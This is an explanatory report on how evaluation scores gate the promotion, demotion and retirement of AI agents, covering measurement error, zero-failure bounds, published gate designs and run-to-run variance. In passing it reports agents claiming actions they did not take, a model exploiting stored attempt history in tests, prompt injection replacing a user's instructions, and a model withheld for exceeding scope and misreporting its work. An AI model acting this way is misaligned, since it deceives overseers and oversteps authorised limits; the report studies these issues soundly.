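# Evaluation scores that promote or demote AI agents, and their measurement error

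## What it means to promote or demote an agent on a score

An AI agent is a language model together with the software that lets it use tools and act over many steps. Companies run agents that answer customers, write code, sort sales leads and check records. Organisations increasingly decide how much an agent may do without a person's approval by using a score, a number that summarises its performance on a set of tasks or over a period of work. Every such score contains error, so an organisation that acts on scores will sometimes give more freedom to an agent that falls short of its standard, and sometimes take freedom away from one that meets it.

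### A refund agent

Suppose a retailer has a customer-service agent that reads complaints, looks up orders and drafts refunds. A clerk checks every draft and releases the money. The retailer is considering letting the agent issue refunds of up to $100 by itself.

Refunds are a common example in the field. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* lists refund approval among the workflows that suit agents, because these decisions depend on exceptions and context that fixed rules handle badly. The guide also recommends that a person oversee actions such as large refunds "until confidence in the agent's reliability grows", but it gives no figure for how much confidence is enough.

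The retailer's agent consists of a language model and a scaffold, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and limits on time or cost that let the model act. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an evaluation of an agent measures the model and the scaffold working together. If the retailer switches to a newer model or rewrites the refund instructions, it has a different agent, and the old score is a measurement of the previous one.

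A score can lead to four decisions about an agent. Deployment puts the agent into service, here with permission to draft. Promotion includes deployment, replacing an older version, and any grant of more autonomy or work, such as permission to issue refunds. Demotion reduces the agent's autonomy, access or work, for instance by sending it back to drafting. Retirement withdraws it permanently. A gate is a rule that turns a score into a decision about deployment or autonomy. *Soei* (2026), a proposal for coding agents, requires separate evidence for each level of autonomy and demotes agents automatically, while *AgentAssay* (2026) sends inconclusive results to a person.

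To get a score, the retailer needs test cases and a way to mark them. Anthropic's guide includes a refund test that is close to what it needs. Code checks that the agent verified the customer's identity, processed a refund of no more than $100, sent a confirmation and closed the ticket, and that the conversation took no more than ten turns. A second language model, the LLM judge, grades the tone, the clarity of the explanation and whether the reply is based on the refund policy. The refund check looks at the final state of the system because an agent can claim to have completed an action when no record of it exists. If the retailer counts a task as a success only when every check passes, the score is the share of tasks that succeed.

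### What companies report

Most first-hand accounts of this practice come from firms that sell agents. Salesforce's *Your AI Agent Needs a Performance Review. Here's How to Give One* (2026) describes a customer, Asymbl, which has about 170 human staff and 200 agents. Sales staff there read one agent's emails line by line every week. When an agent misses a goal, a manager studies the failed session and rewrites the script that governs its behaviour, a process Salesforce likens to a performance improvement plan. The article reports no agent that gained or lost authority because a score crossed a threshold, so the process is closer to coaching than to promotion or demotion.

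Salesforce describes more measurement for the agent on its own Help site. *You're Live with Agentforce* reports weekly reviews of resolution rates, automated monitoring every 15 minutes, LLM judges with pass/fail rules, and a question asking customers whether the answer solved their problem. Salesforce has also reported that in one September week the agent handled over 61,000 requests and resolved more than 39,000, or roughly 64%.

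GitLab's *UX maturity guidelines for AI-assisted features* tie release to evidence. They hold some features back from general availability until confidence in them increases, and recommend testing with at least 100 prompts. The guidelines cover AI features in general, many of which are not agents.

Gartner (2026), a consultancy, predicts that 40% of enterprises will "demote or decommission" autonomous agents by 2027, after production incidents expose gaps in governance. This is a forecast, not data on past demotions, and Gartner sells advice on the subject. Its ladder of autonomy fits the refund case well. An agent first drafts, then acts with approval for every action, then acts alone while people review exceptions and logs. Together, these accounts make it believable that some firms routinely review and score their agents, but they are much weaker evidence of how often firms make decisions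 based on a score alone.

### The score and the true success rate

The retailer wants to know how the agent will do on refund requests it has not yet seen. The true success rate is the share of tasks of a stated kind that the agent would complete correctly in the long run. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, a framework from Scale AI, which sells evaluation services, write a closely related quantity as an expectation:

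R = E[u(x)]

Here x is a task drawn at random from all the tasks in a workflow, and u(x) is 1 if the work on it succeeds and 0 if it fails. R describes the agent together with any human review; without review, it is the agent's own true success rate. Nobody observes R directly, so the retailer has only an average over n test tasks, which would have been different with other tasks or on another day. *evalci* (2026), a software library for comparing evaluations, describes such a result as a noisy estimate of the underlying quantity, "not the quantity itself".

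Two kinds of error make the score differ from the true rate, and they need different remedies. Random error comes from chance differences in which requests are in the test and how the agent behaves on the day. Anthropic notes that an agent may pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. These errors can raise or lower the score, so they average out as the number of tasks and runs grows.

Systematic error pushes the score the same way every time. Anthropic reports that its model Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on the CORE-Bench benchmark. A researcher then found that the grader marked "96.12" wrong because the expected answer was "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some tasks were impossible to reproduce exactly. After repairs, and with a less constrained scaffold, the score was 95%. The new scaffold also changed the agent, so not all of the 53-point difference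 can be counted as measurement error. Running the faulty test ten times would mostly have produced a more precise 42%. Systematic error can also raise scores. In some internal tests, Anthropic found the model reading the stored history of earlier attempts, which gave it an unfair advantage.

The retailer's score could have a systematic error if the test set contained only tidy requests with the order number attached. Testing the agent on a thousand more of these would not show how it handles untidy ones.

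### Standard error and confidence interval

Random error has a usable formula. If an agent's true success rate is p and the test consists of n independent tasks, the standard error of the score, its typical distance from p, is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

Because p is unknown, the evaluator uses the observed score in its place. An agent that succeeds on 90 of 100 tasks has a standard error of √(0.9 × 0.1 / 100), which is 0.03, or 3 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends about 1.96 standard errors to either side of the score, from 84% to 96% in this case. If the test were repeated many times, about 95% of the intervals built this way would contain the true rate. Quadrupling the number of tasks halves the width of the interval, so 360 successes in 400 tasks give an interval of 87% to 93%.

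The interval covers random error only. A grader that is always too strict shifts the whole interval, and the interval's width does not reveal this error. The formula also assumes that results are independent, but repeated runs of the same task are not fully independent. Drawing on earlier work, *evalci* reports that standard errors that account for this repetition can be more than three times as large as simple ones. Reporting even simple standard errors is fairly recent in this field. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) found them still noticeably absent from traditional question-and-answer evaluations of language models.

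### Twenty out of twenty

Suppose the retailer requires a true success rate of 99% before the agent may issue refunds. A false promotion is when an agent is promoted with a true rate below 99%, and a false demotion is when an agent loses autonomy despite a true rate of 99% or better. Wrongly withholding a promotion wastes money just as a false demotion does, because the clerk keeps checking drafts that don't need checking.

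The agent now handles all 20 test refunds correctly, so its score is 100%. With p = 1, the standard-error formula gives an error of zero, which is wrong because 20 correct refunds don't rule out mistakes on later ones.

A better approach is to ask how poor an agent could be and still have a fair chance of a perfect run. An agent with true success rate p gets 20 independent tasks right with probability p²⁰. Setting that probability to 5% gives

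p = 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.861

An agent with a true success rate below 86.1% would score 20 out of 20 less than 5% of the time. A perfect score therefore gives a one-sided 95% upper bound of 13.9% on the failure rate. The retailer asked for at most 1%, so a perfect score doesn't show that the agent meets the requirement.

Medicine has long faced this problem with operations in which nothing has yet gone wrong. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, a reminder for surgeons, credits the statistician Hanley with a 1983 shortcut called the rule of three. Under this rule, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n cases without a failure is about 3/n. For 20 tasks without a failure, that gives 15%, which is slightly too high, but the approximation improves as n grows. In manufacturing, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Setting an Upper Confidence Bound* (2009) covers the equivalent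 case of samples with no defective items.

The same equation, turned round, tells the retailer how long the test must be. Jose (2023), writing for quality engineers, gives it as n = ln(1 − C) / ln(R), where C is the confidence level and R the success rate to support. At 95% confidence the results are:

| True success rate to support | Tasks needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 95% | 59 |
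| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

The retailer needs 299 refunds in a row without a mistake. If it plans for a test that allows one failure, it needs 473. These figures are minimums because they assume that the test refunds resemble the real ones and that the grader judges all of them correctly.

Anthropic calls 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures a great start for a team building an agent, because early changes have large effects that a small test can detect. It adds that mature agents may need larger tests. The advice is reasonable for finding faults, but 20 to 50 tasks cannot show that an agent meets a 99% standard, even if the agent passes them all. A perfect result on GitLab's 100 prompts would support a claim of only about 97%.

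The agent with 20 successes may well have a true success rate of 99.9%. But an agent with a true rate of 95%, which fails five times as often as the retailer allows, would also get 20 out of 20 in about 36% of attempts. How often a gate lets such agents through depends on the gate and on the mix of candidates.

### What the two mistakes cost

How much of this doubt is tolerable depends on the money at stake, or on whatever other harm a mistake does. Suppose the retailer receives 10,000 refund requests a month, a clerk's check costs $0.50 and catches every error, and an uncaught wrong refund costs $50. (These figures are invented.) Dropping the checks saves $5,000 a month, but if the agent gets 1 refund in 100 wrong, its errors also cost $5,000. The retailer would therefore require at least 99% accuracy before dropping the checks.

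Now simplify further and suppose the agent's true success rate is either 99.9% or 86%. Promoting the better agent means 10 wrong refunds a month and a net gain of $4,500. Promoting the worse one means 1,400 wrong refunds and a net loss of $65,000. If q is the probability that this is the better agent, promotion pays on average only when

4,500 × q > 65,000 × (1 − q)

which requires q to be above roughly 94%. If the retailer can claw back most wrong payments, so that each costs only $5, the worse agent loses it just $2,000 a month and promotion pays once q passes 29%. The agent and the test results are the same in both cases. (The probability q is not the 95% of a confidence interval. It depends as well on how common good agents were among the candidates before anyone ran the test.)

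This sum weights every failure equally, though real failures differ in severity. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, object that an average success rate does not distinguish a harmless formatting slip from the deletion of files. They compute a separate safety score, 1 minus the product of a violation's probability and its expected severity, and leave it out of their overall reliability average because averaging would hide a rare catastrophe. An agent that fails on 1% of refund requests by asking a needless question has the same success rate as one that fails on 1% by paying a fraudster, but the retailer should not apply the same gate to both.

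The harm an agent's failures do also depends on whether people can catch them in time. Chatrath and colleagues argue that an 80% success rate does not by itself make an agent ready or unready, since much depends on whether a reviewer can be pointed to the wrong 20%. They tested 16 agent systems on a clinical-audit workflow with 750 cases. For each system they chose the cheapest policy for sending verdicts to a human, then tested that policy, unchanged, on cases not used to choose it. GPT-5.4 was right on 72.8% of cases and Sonnet 5 on 72.5%, a gap far smaller than the standard error of a 750-case test, which is about 1.6 points. To qualify at a 76% reliability target, however, GPT-5.4 needed human review of 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 of 29.6%. This is one workflow, and the result comes from a company in the evaluation business. Still, a hospital that promoted on accuracy alone would have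 picked GPT-5.4 and paid clinicians to check about a third more cases than with Sonnet 5.

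## The rules that turn scores into promotion, demotion and retirement

To turn a score into a decision about what an agent may do, the retailer must specify what the score measures, over what stretch of work, how good the result must be, who makes the decision, and how a demoted agent can earn back its freedom. Published designs differ on all five points, and several leave one unspecified.

### The parts of a gate

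The score could be the share of test refunds that pass every check, or the share of live drafts that the clerk releases unchanged. The two can differ because a clerk may reword a draft whose refund was right, or release a wrong one without noticing.

The gate averages the agent's scores over a stretch of work called the window. A longer window reduces random error but takes longer to reflect a change. Suppose the agent has been right on 95% of refunds and a faulty update cuts that to 70%. Fifty refunds later, a window of 50 shows 70%, while a window of 500 still shows 92.5%. If the window is measured in weeks, random error also varies with the number of refunds, since four weeks may contain a dozen or thousands.

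The threshold may be a fixed standard, such as 99%, or the score of the version already in service. A gate can also have two thresholds, such as promotion at 99% and demotion below 97%, so that an agent scoring close to 99% doesn't repeatedly gain and lose its permission.

The decision to promote or demote an agent can be made by software that applies the threshold or by a named person who has to sign. In many designs, a person approves promotions and software carries out demotions. Reinstating a demoted agent may require a waiting period, a new test or a new signature. If the retailer repairs the agent by changing its model or prompts, strictly speaking it should start collecting evidence again from zero.

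### The Digital Apprentice

Weber and Taneja, who work for the company Pheo, specify most of these parts in *The Digital Apprentice* (2026). Their framework grants autonomy separately for each skill, so an agent could issue refunds on its own while a person still approves its address changes.

Every skill starts at Pre-L0, where the agent only observes people at work. After a set number of sessions, a person may admit the skill to L0, the sandbox, where the agent writes drafts and a supervisor reviews all of them. At L1, the agent's outputs are meant for real use, but a person approves each one before it has any outside effect. At L2, the agent acts alone under continuous monitoring, and people step in only for exceptions.

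The move from Pre-L0 to L0 needs only a person's approval. Later promotions depend on the correction rate, the share of outputs in a window W that a person had to correct:

ρ(W) = (1/|W|) × Σ c(x)

Here |W| is the number of outputs in the window, and c(x) is 1 if output x needed correcting and 0 if it didn't. If the clerk corrects 4 of 50 refund drafts, ρ is 8%. Promotion then requires all of the following:

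- C1, improvement: the correction rate is lower than it was three windows earlier.
- C2, a low remaining rate: the correction rate is at or below a fixed limit.
- Q1, quality: if the organisation has a validated automatic scorer, a set share of the outputs must reach an acceptable score.
- A person records an explicit authorisation.

In an example with windows of 50 drafts and a limit of 5%, the clerk corrects 9, 7, 6, 3 and 2 drafts in five successive windows. (Weber and Taneja give no figure for the limit, so the 5% is invented.) The correction rate in the fourth window is 6%, well below the 18% of the first but still over the limit. In the fifth it is 4%, down from 14% in the second, so the agent meets C1 and C2. It still needs a signature and, if there is a scorer, the scorer's result.

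Agents that are good from the start often fail C1. With windows of 50, an agent whose drafts need correction at a steady 2% rate would satisfy C1 in only about 35% of checks, because its rate has little room to fall. It can't satisfy C1 if it needed no corrections three windows ago. C1 makes sense for an agent that is still learning, but C2 alone would work better for one that is already competent when it starts.

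The system lowers a skill's tier without approval when the correction rate exceeds a separate demotion limit or when the inputs look too unfamiliar. To regain the tier, the agent must meet the full promotion rule again and obtain a new authorisation. The correction rate is an unreliable basis for either decision because it also falls when a reviewer stops checking carefully. Weber and Taneja recommend planting known errors from time to time to detect this.

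Weber and Taneja's pilot didn't test the promotion rule. No skill moved up or down a tier, so the pilot gives no estimate of how often the rule would promote the wrong agent. It used 40 to 60 prompts per arm, with one language model writing answers and another grading them on six dimensions of quality. The mean grade was 0.717 with plain document retrieval and 0.957 after the system had organised an expert's methods and style into reference material. They report no confidence intervals, significance tests or measure of agreement between graders.

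Testing a gate requires candidates whose quality is already known. In *Skillsets on the Chain*, Gao, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested a check on third-party skills that agents install. They submitted 50 AI models, 40 honestly described and 10 adversarial, and the check classified all 50 correctly. By the calculation used for the 20 perfect refunds, catching all 10 adversarial models is compatible with a long-run catch rate as low as 74%.

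### Three verdicts and two kinds of change

A gate that can only pass or fail an agent forces a decision even when the data don't support one. *AgentAssay* adds a third verdict, inconclusive, for tests with too few runs to separate a real difference from noise. A pass allows deployment, a fail blocks it, and an inconclusive result goes to manual review.

How wide the middle band is may come as a surprise. Suppose the retailer sets a threshold of 90% and runs 100 test refunds. It uses a 95% Wilson interval, a version of the confidence interval that behaves better in small samples and that *AgentAssay* also favours. If a pass requires the whole interval to lie above 90%, the agent needs at least 96 successes. With 84 or fewer it fails. Anything from 85 to 95 is inconclusive, including a score that is five points above the threshold. (A beta-binomial gate poses the same question as a probability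 that the true rate clears the threshold.)

Narrowing that band costs money. *AgentAssay* estimates that detecting a 10-point drop takes about 100 runs per scenario, with a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 10% chance of missing the drop. A suite of 50 scenarios therefore needs 5,000 runs per check, which would cost $25,000 to $75,000 at $5 to $15 per run. The paper's own experiments cost much less, at $227 for 7,605 runs, or about 3 cents each. In those experiments, sequential testing, which stops as soon as the evidence is strong enough, cut the number of runs by 78%.

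The total scores of two versions don't show how many working cases the new one breaks, which matters to users if it replaces the old one. Suppose the current refund agent passes 90 of 100 cases and the new one passes 92. The new version may have fixed two failures and broken nothing, or it may have fixed all ten and broken eight refunds that used to work.

*AgentDevel* (Zhang, 2026) bases the release decision on which cases change between pass and fail. The pipeline produces one release candidate at a time and runs it on the same development cases as the current version. It then calculates the share of previously passing cases that now fail and the share of previously failing cases that now pass. In the example with eight breakages, these rates are 8 out of 90 and 10 out of 10. A high breakage rate counts as a release accident, and the fixes should fall mainly among the faults that the change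 was meant to cure. The pipeline makes the candidate the official version if it is accepted and discards it otherwise.

Zhang sets no universal thresholds, so each team still has to decide how many breakages are too many, and some breakages will be noise. In the extreme case where every refund independently has a 90% chance of success, testing an unchanged agent twice would show about nine newly broken and nine newly fixed cases per 100. The gate also uses the same cases that guided the repairs, so a candidate that learned the quirks of those cases could pass every gate before the single final evaluation on a held-out set. Zhang reports that the pipeline raised an agent's score on SWE-bench Lite, a set of coding tasks, from 11% to 22%, but the diagnosis and repair steps contributed to that gain along with the gate.

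### How averages hide a severe failure

For an agent already at work, a common device is the moving average, which gives recent tasks more weight. After each task the system computes

new score = (1 − a) × old score + a × result

where the result is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. With a = 0.05, one failure takes a perfect score from 100% to 95%, and after 14 successes the score is back above 97.5%. In the long run such a score is about as noisy as a plain average of 39 tasks. It also forgets every failure at the same rate, however severe.

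Engineers at Ericsson propose a relative of this for telecom networks. Under the scheme of Sharma, Uttam and Kumar (2026), in *Toward Standardized Cross-Vendor Agent Tool Trust Management in Autonomous Networks*, each tool that agents call starts with 100 points and loses some for bad behaviour:

trust score = max(0, 100 − Σ wᵢ pᵢ)

Each penalty p runs from 0 to 100 and each w is a weight. Penalties for anomalies decay with time. In the worked example, a tool's recommendations drift from the approved settings (18 points), network performance suffers (10 points) and an anomaly follows (3 points). This lowers the score to 69, just below the threshold of 70 for closer monitoring. In another example, however, touching equipment outside the tool's permitted scope deducts only 15 points. Unless the same event triggers other penalties, the score is 85 and the tool keeps its full privileges. The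 numbers are illustrative and the evaluation was a simulation.

Any weighted average can hide a very low score in one area behind high scores in the others. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026), a project from an internship programme of India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, combines ten scores into one composite out of 100. Security has a weight of 0.08, so an agent that scores 0 for security and 95 for everything else gets a composite of 0.92 × 95, or 87.4. A retailer that promotes agents at 85 would promote this one despite its security score of 0.

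To prevent this, Nag and colleagues add a cap. If security, faithfulness to what the tools returned, or execution integrity (whether the agent followed the expected steps) scores 29.9 or less, the composite can't exceed 30. The cap works on the case it was designed for, but it leaves gaps:

| Scores | Weighted average | After the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Security 0, the other nine at 95 | 87.4 | 30 |
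| Security 30, the other nine at 95 | 89.8 | 89.8 |
| Instruction integrity 0, the other nine at 95 | 80.8 | 80.8 |

A change of a tenth of a point in the security score can thus move the composite by almost 60 points, so a small grading error near the threshold can greatly change the result. Instruction integrity has no cap, although a score near 0 means that an attacker's instructions replaced the user's. Such an attack may well lower the security score too. Nag and colleagues rank models by their mean composite over nine tasks, which can undo the cap's protection. An agent with 95 on eight tasks and a capped 30 on the ninth would have a mean of 87.8. They describe their weights for modules and attack types as defaults that still need calibration.

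The simpler remedy is to drop the composite and give each quantity its own threshold. *Automated Self-Testing as a Quality Gate* (Maiorano, 2026) does this for an internally deployed marketing assistant. The gate promotes a build if it reaches 80% on task success, 90% on keeping track of context, 95% on safety tests and 80% on citing evidence, and if 95% of its responses arrive within 15 seconds. It rolls the build back if any measure falls below 70% of its threshold, and holds near misses for an engineer.

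Over 38 runs, this gate rejected two builds outright, both for poor citation of evidence. Without the citation threshold, it would have promoted both. The case is small and comes from the system's own developer, but it shows that separate thresholds can catch failures the other measures miss. The 70% rule is harder to defend for safety, where it puts the rejection line at 66.5%, so a build that fails three safety tests in ten is only held for triage. The task threshold was also based on the system's existing scores, 92% to 95%, minus a margin, and users may need more than that.

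### Published schemes with promotion criteria

*The Agentic Trust Framework* (2026), from the Cloud Security Alliance, a computer security non-profit, is the most explicit industry scheme. A company, MassiveScale.AI, sells help with adopting it. Agents begin as Interns, which may read data and report but not change anything. The table gives the main requirements for each promotion.

| Promotion to | Minimum time at the level below | Accuracy | Who must approve |
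|---|---|---|---|
| Junior: recommends, and a person approves every action | 2 weeks | No figure | Technical and business owners |
| Senior: acts, then notifies people | 4 weeks | Over 95% | The same, plus the security team |
| Principal: acts alone within its domain | 8 weeks | Over 99% | The same, plus the risk committee |

Agents must also pass security checks, show business value and have no critical incidents at their current level. Failing any one of these requirements prevents promotion, so a good financial return can't make up for a breach. The alliance lists automated refunds within limits as an example of Senior work.

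The framework sets a minimum time but no minimum number of tasks. An agent that made 20 recommendations in four weeks, all correct, would satisfy the accuracy rule for Senior, though 20 results are too few to show that its accuracy is at least 95%. The Cloud Security Alliance also describes the 95% as an acceptance rate, which measures how often people approved the recommendations and depends on how closely they checked them.

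It describes only one case of use, by an unnamed healthcare IT team that had narrowly avoided an incident with an over-privileged automation. The team kept a new agent at read-only for two weeks, then let it propose fixes for the next four weeks. People approved more than 95% of its proposals without changes. The account omits the number of proposals and whether the agent ever reached Senior.

The one firm demotion rule in the February article is that any significant incident automatically demotes a Principal. A later article, the Cloud Security Alliance's *Every RSAC Keynote Asked the Same Five Questions*, mentions explicit demotion gates at all four levels.

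Governments have been less specific. Singapore launched a framework for agents in January 2026, which MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) presents as guidance on responsible deployment. The country's media regulator updated it in May, according to Rahmat Lim's *IMDA updates Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026). The framework includes limits on an agent's autonomy and access, checkpoints where a person must give approval, and baseline testing, according to FutureCIO's *Singapore unveils new Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*. An organisation could use these to build a gate, but it would still have to choose its own thresholds. Weber and Taneja, who are promoting a more detailed scheme, call the framework high-level.

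### OpenAI and GPT-6.1 Astra

Developers of the most capable models face a similar decision before each release, and it affects far more users. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its leading model, in October 2026, but shelved it in late September. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation" (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*). The model also fell short in telling users what work it had done.

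The model had become less prone to giving up on hard tasks, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns*, but OpenAI didn't let that gain offset the failure. In this report's terms, OpenAI used separate measures instead of a composite score to withhold a promotion.

The size of the shortfall isn't public. Jain said the model did worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, according to The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*. The press reports, which all draw on a single Wall Street Journal report, don't identify the evaluations. They may resemble tests in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published for the earlier model, which has separate tests for respecting warnings, deception in coding and honesty when a search tool is broken. Without scores,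 thresholds and numbers of runs, nobody outside OpenAI can judge whether the differences exceeded random error.

OpenAI released a new version, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). The article includes OpenAI's claims about better documents and a benchmark of professional work, but no results for the tests that the previous version failed.

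In August, OpenAI had used a different kind of gate, one that a model triggers by being too capable. After internal tests, the company said it "cannot rule out" that Astra had critical cyber capabilities, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). It expanded safety testing and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. Being unable to rule out a dangerous capability was enough for OpenAI to impose restrictions, whereas an inconclusive test of the refund agent is a reason to keep the clerk.

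### Retirement

An agent can be retired because it scored badly or because its owner found a newer or cheaper one. An agent that was replaced may have met its standard until then, so a count of retirements that mixes the two will overstate how often agents fail. Sharma and colleagues give each removed tool a reason code that distinguishes loss of trust from replacement by a new version, withdrawal by the vendor and a decision by the operator. A tool that has lost all trust stays on record until an operator confirms its removal.

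There is very little evidence that organisations withdraw agents over poor scores. Sharma and colleagues propose a design tested in simulation. Gartner's forecast combines demoted and decommissioned agents in one figure. Maiorano's gate rejected two builds, but these were versions under internal testing, and the assistant itself continued. None of these sources includes a count of agents that an organisation permanently withdrew because of a score.

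There is slightly more evidence on replacement. In *AgentDevel*, every accepted candidate replaces its predecessor, and Zhang ran that process on four benchmarks, though not in a working business. If the replacement is cheaper, the buyer may accept a slightly worse score. *AgentAssay* defines a regression as a fall of more than a chosen margin below the old version. With a margin of three points, a retailer's agent could fall from 99% to 96%, then 93%, then 90% over three replacements without a regression at any step. Also checking each new version against the original 99% standard would stop this decline at the first replacement.

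### Automatic demotion or human review

Speed is the main argument for letting software demote an agent. With the invented refund figures, leaving the 86% agent in charge loses the retailer about $2,170 a day, while mistakenly sending the 99.9% agent back to drafting forgoes $150 a day. So demoting the bad agent one day late costs about as much as wrongly restricting the good one for two weeks. A rule fixed in advance also makes it harder for a manager who championed the agent to delay its demotion for one more week of data.

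A good argument for human review is that scores can fall for reasons unrelated to the agent. Weber and Taneja distinguish between an agent getting worse, an expert changing methods and someone revising the rubric. Rolling the agent back is right only in the first case, yet their correction-rate trigger could fire in all three. A faulty grader like the one that marked "96.12" wrong could also cause a sound agent to be demoted overnight.

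Waiting periods are one attempt at a compromise, but the delay can be harmful. Sharma and colleagues make a tool spend 24 hours under closer monitoring before it can lose the power to change settings, so that a brief disturbance during planned maintenance doesn't trigger a restriction. The wait applies even when the score falls from 80 to 20 in one step. Full revocation takes at least another four hours, unless the operator changes the policy itself. The scheme therefore reacts most slowly to the tools with the most freedom, whereas a newly installed tool loses all access immediately after a critical violation.

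It is better to restrict the refund agent first and investigate afterwards, because the restriction causes little disruption and is easy to reverse. A person can then look for the cause within a day or two, and restore the permission if the grader or the test was at fault. This only works if a clerk is still available to handle the agent's drafts. At 10,000 requests a month, demotion puts about 330 drafts a day back in the queue, and a retailer that has moved its clerks to other work would avoid wrong refunds but issue late ones. Lowering the agent's limit from $100 to $20 would keep part of the service running while someone finds out what went wrong.

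## Why the same agent gets different scores

If the retailer tests its refund agent on Monday and again on Tuesday without changing anything, it will usually get two different scores. When the gate's threshold lies between them, the agent qualifies for its new permission on only one of the two days. Part of the difference comes from the model and part from the computers and services around it. If the retailer also draws new test refunds, they add to the difference. The size of each part determines whether the retailer should pay for more tasks or for more runs (passes through the whole test).

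### Where the variation comes from

The test refunds are a sample of all the requests customers might send, and some samples are easier than others. An agent that handles split shipments badly will score higher on a test that happens to contain few of them. Repeating the test doesn't reveal this error, because it uses the same refunds each time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the example of a model whose answer to a given question never changes and that gets 50 of 100 true-or-false questions right. On a different set of 100 questions, its score would typically change by about 5, so a rival's score of 52 doesn't show that the rival is better.

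The model also adds variation. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing each at random according to the probabilities it computes for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how strongly this choice favours the most likely tokens. Each step depends on everything the agent has written and every tool result so far, so one different word can lead to a different search and eventually a different outcome.

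Even at temperature 0, where the model always picks the most likely token, two runs can differ because computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order depends on the hardware and on how the server groups requests. When two tokens are almost equally likely, this difference can change which one the model picks.

Tools and infrastructure can also change an agent's score. An order database may time out on one run and respond on the next. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports results for the same Claude model and scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a coding benchmark, under six resource settings. The strictest setting shut down the agent's workspace whenever it exceeded the benchmark's recommended resources, even briefly, and the most generous had no limit. Infrastructure errors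 fell from 5.8% under the strictest setting to 0.5% with no limit, and the success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

As the resource limit rose to three times the recommended level, errors fell to 2.1%, but the score changed no more than chance would explain, because most of the crashed attempts would have failed anyway. Above that level, the success rate rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6. The benchmark had become easier because the agent could now install large software packages and run tests that needed a lot of memory. When two organisations use different memory limits, the resulting gap in their scores is a systematic error, which more runs won't remove.

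On SWE-bench, another coding benchmark, five times the memory raised the score by only 1.54 points, tested on 227 problems with ten attempts at each. Extra resources moved scores in the same direction across Anthropic's own models, but the company hasn't rigorously tested anyone else's. Anthropic also noticed that pass rates changed with the time of day, probably because the model responds more slowly when traffic is heavy, but it hasn't measured this. It advises being sceptical of leads below 3 points unless the setups are documented and matched.

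Infrastructure can also change which tasks count. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, OpenAI tested its o3 and o4-mini models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure trouble. If the 23 missing problems were unusually hard, leaving them out raised the scores.

### Ten runs of an unchanged agent

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) measured how much an agent's scores vary when the agent is unchanged. They used SWE-bench Verified, in which agents fix real software problems and automated tests check the fixes. They combined three models (Qwen3-32B, DeepSWE-preview and Devstral-2) with two scaffolds, a minimal one called nano-agent and a fuller one called R2E-Gym. They tested each of the six agents at its usual temperature and at temperature 0. Each of the 12 configurations attempted all 500 tasks ten times,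 producing 60,000 trajectories (complete records of single attempts).

A configuration's best and worst runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points. DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent solved 28.8% of the tasks in one run and 32.4% in another. The standard deviation across runs ranged from 0.7 to 1.8 points, with a median of 1.5. With a standard deviation of 1.5 points, two runs of an unchanged agent would differ by 2 points or more about a third of the time. Many papers claim improvements of that size from a single run.

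Lowering the temperature to 0 didn't make scores steadier. The standard deviation rose for four of the six agents and stayed the same for the other two, though ten runs are too few to show that any of these rises is real. The lower temperature also changed how well some agents performed. DeepSWE-preview with R2E-Gym solved 34.4% of tasks at its usual temperature and 19.2% at 0, so an evaluator who lowered the temperature to get a steadier score would have measured a much weaker agent.

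Runs of the same task typically diverge within the first 1% of the trajectory. For DeepSWE-preview with nano-agent, the median first difference was at the 5th token at the usual temperature and the 56th at temperature 0. In one case, two runs of Qwen3-32B at temperature 0 wrote the same 93 tokens about a change to Django, a web framework. Then one proposed to search for a piece of code, and the other proposed to check the source. The first looked in a single file and put its patch in the wrong place, which broke the program. The second searched the whole directory, found the right place and solved the task.

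These figures come from one coding benchmark and from openly available models that solved between 16% and 64% of it. A much better agent's score can't vary as much. If an agent's true success rate is 99% on 500 tasks, the standard deviation between runs can't exceed 0.44 points, although even that is large for a retailer that tolerates only 1 failure in 100. Many working agents shorten or summarise long conversations, but neither scaffold did, so the study doesn't measure any variation that this step adds.

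### At least one success, or success every time

Repeated runs also show how consistently an agent solves each task. Two measures summarise this. The first, pass@k, is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. The second, pass^k, is the probability that all k succeed. If the agent has attempted a task m times and succeeded c times, the estimates for that task are

pass@k = 1 − C(m − c, k) / C(m, k)

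pass^k = C(c, k) / C(m, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. The evaluator then averages over all tasks. For a task solved in 8 of 10 runs, there are 252 ways to choose five runs and 56 of them contain only successes, so pass^5 is 22%. At least one success is certain, because only two runs failed, so pass@5 is 100%.

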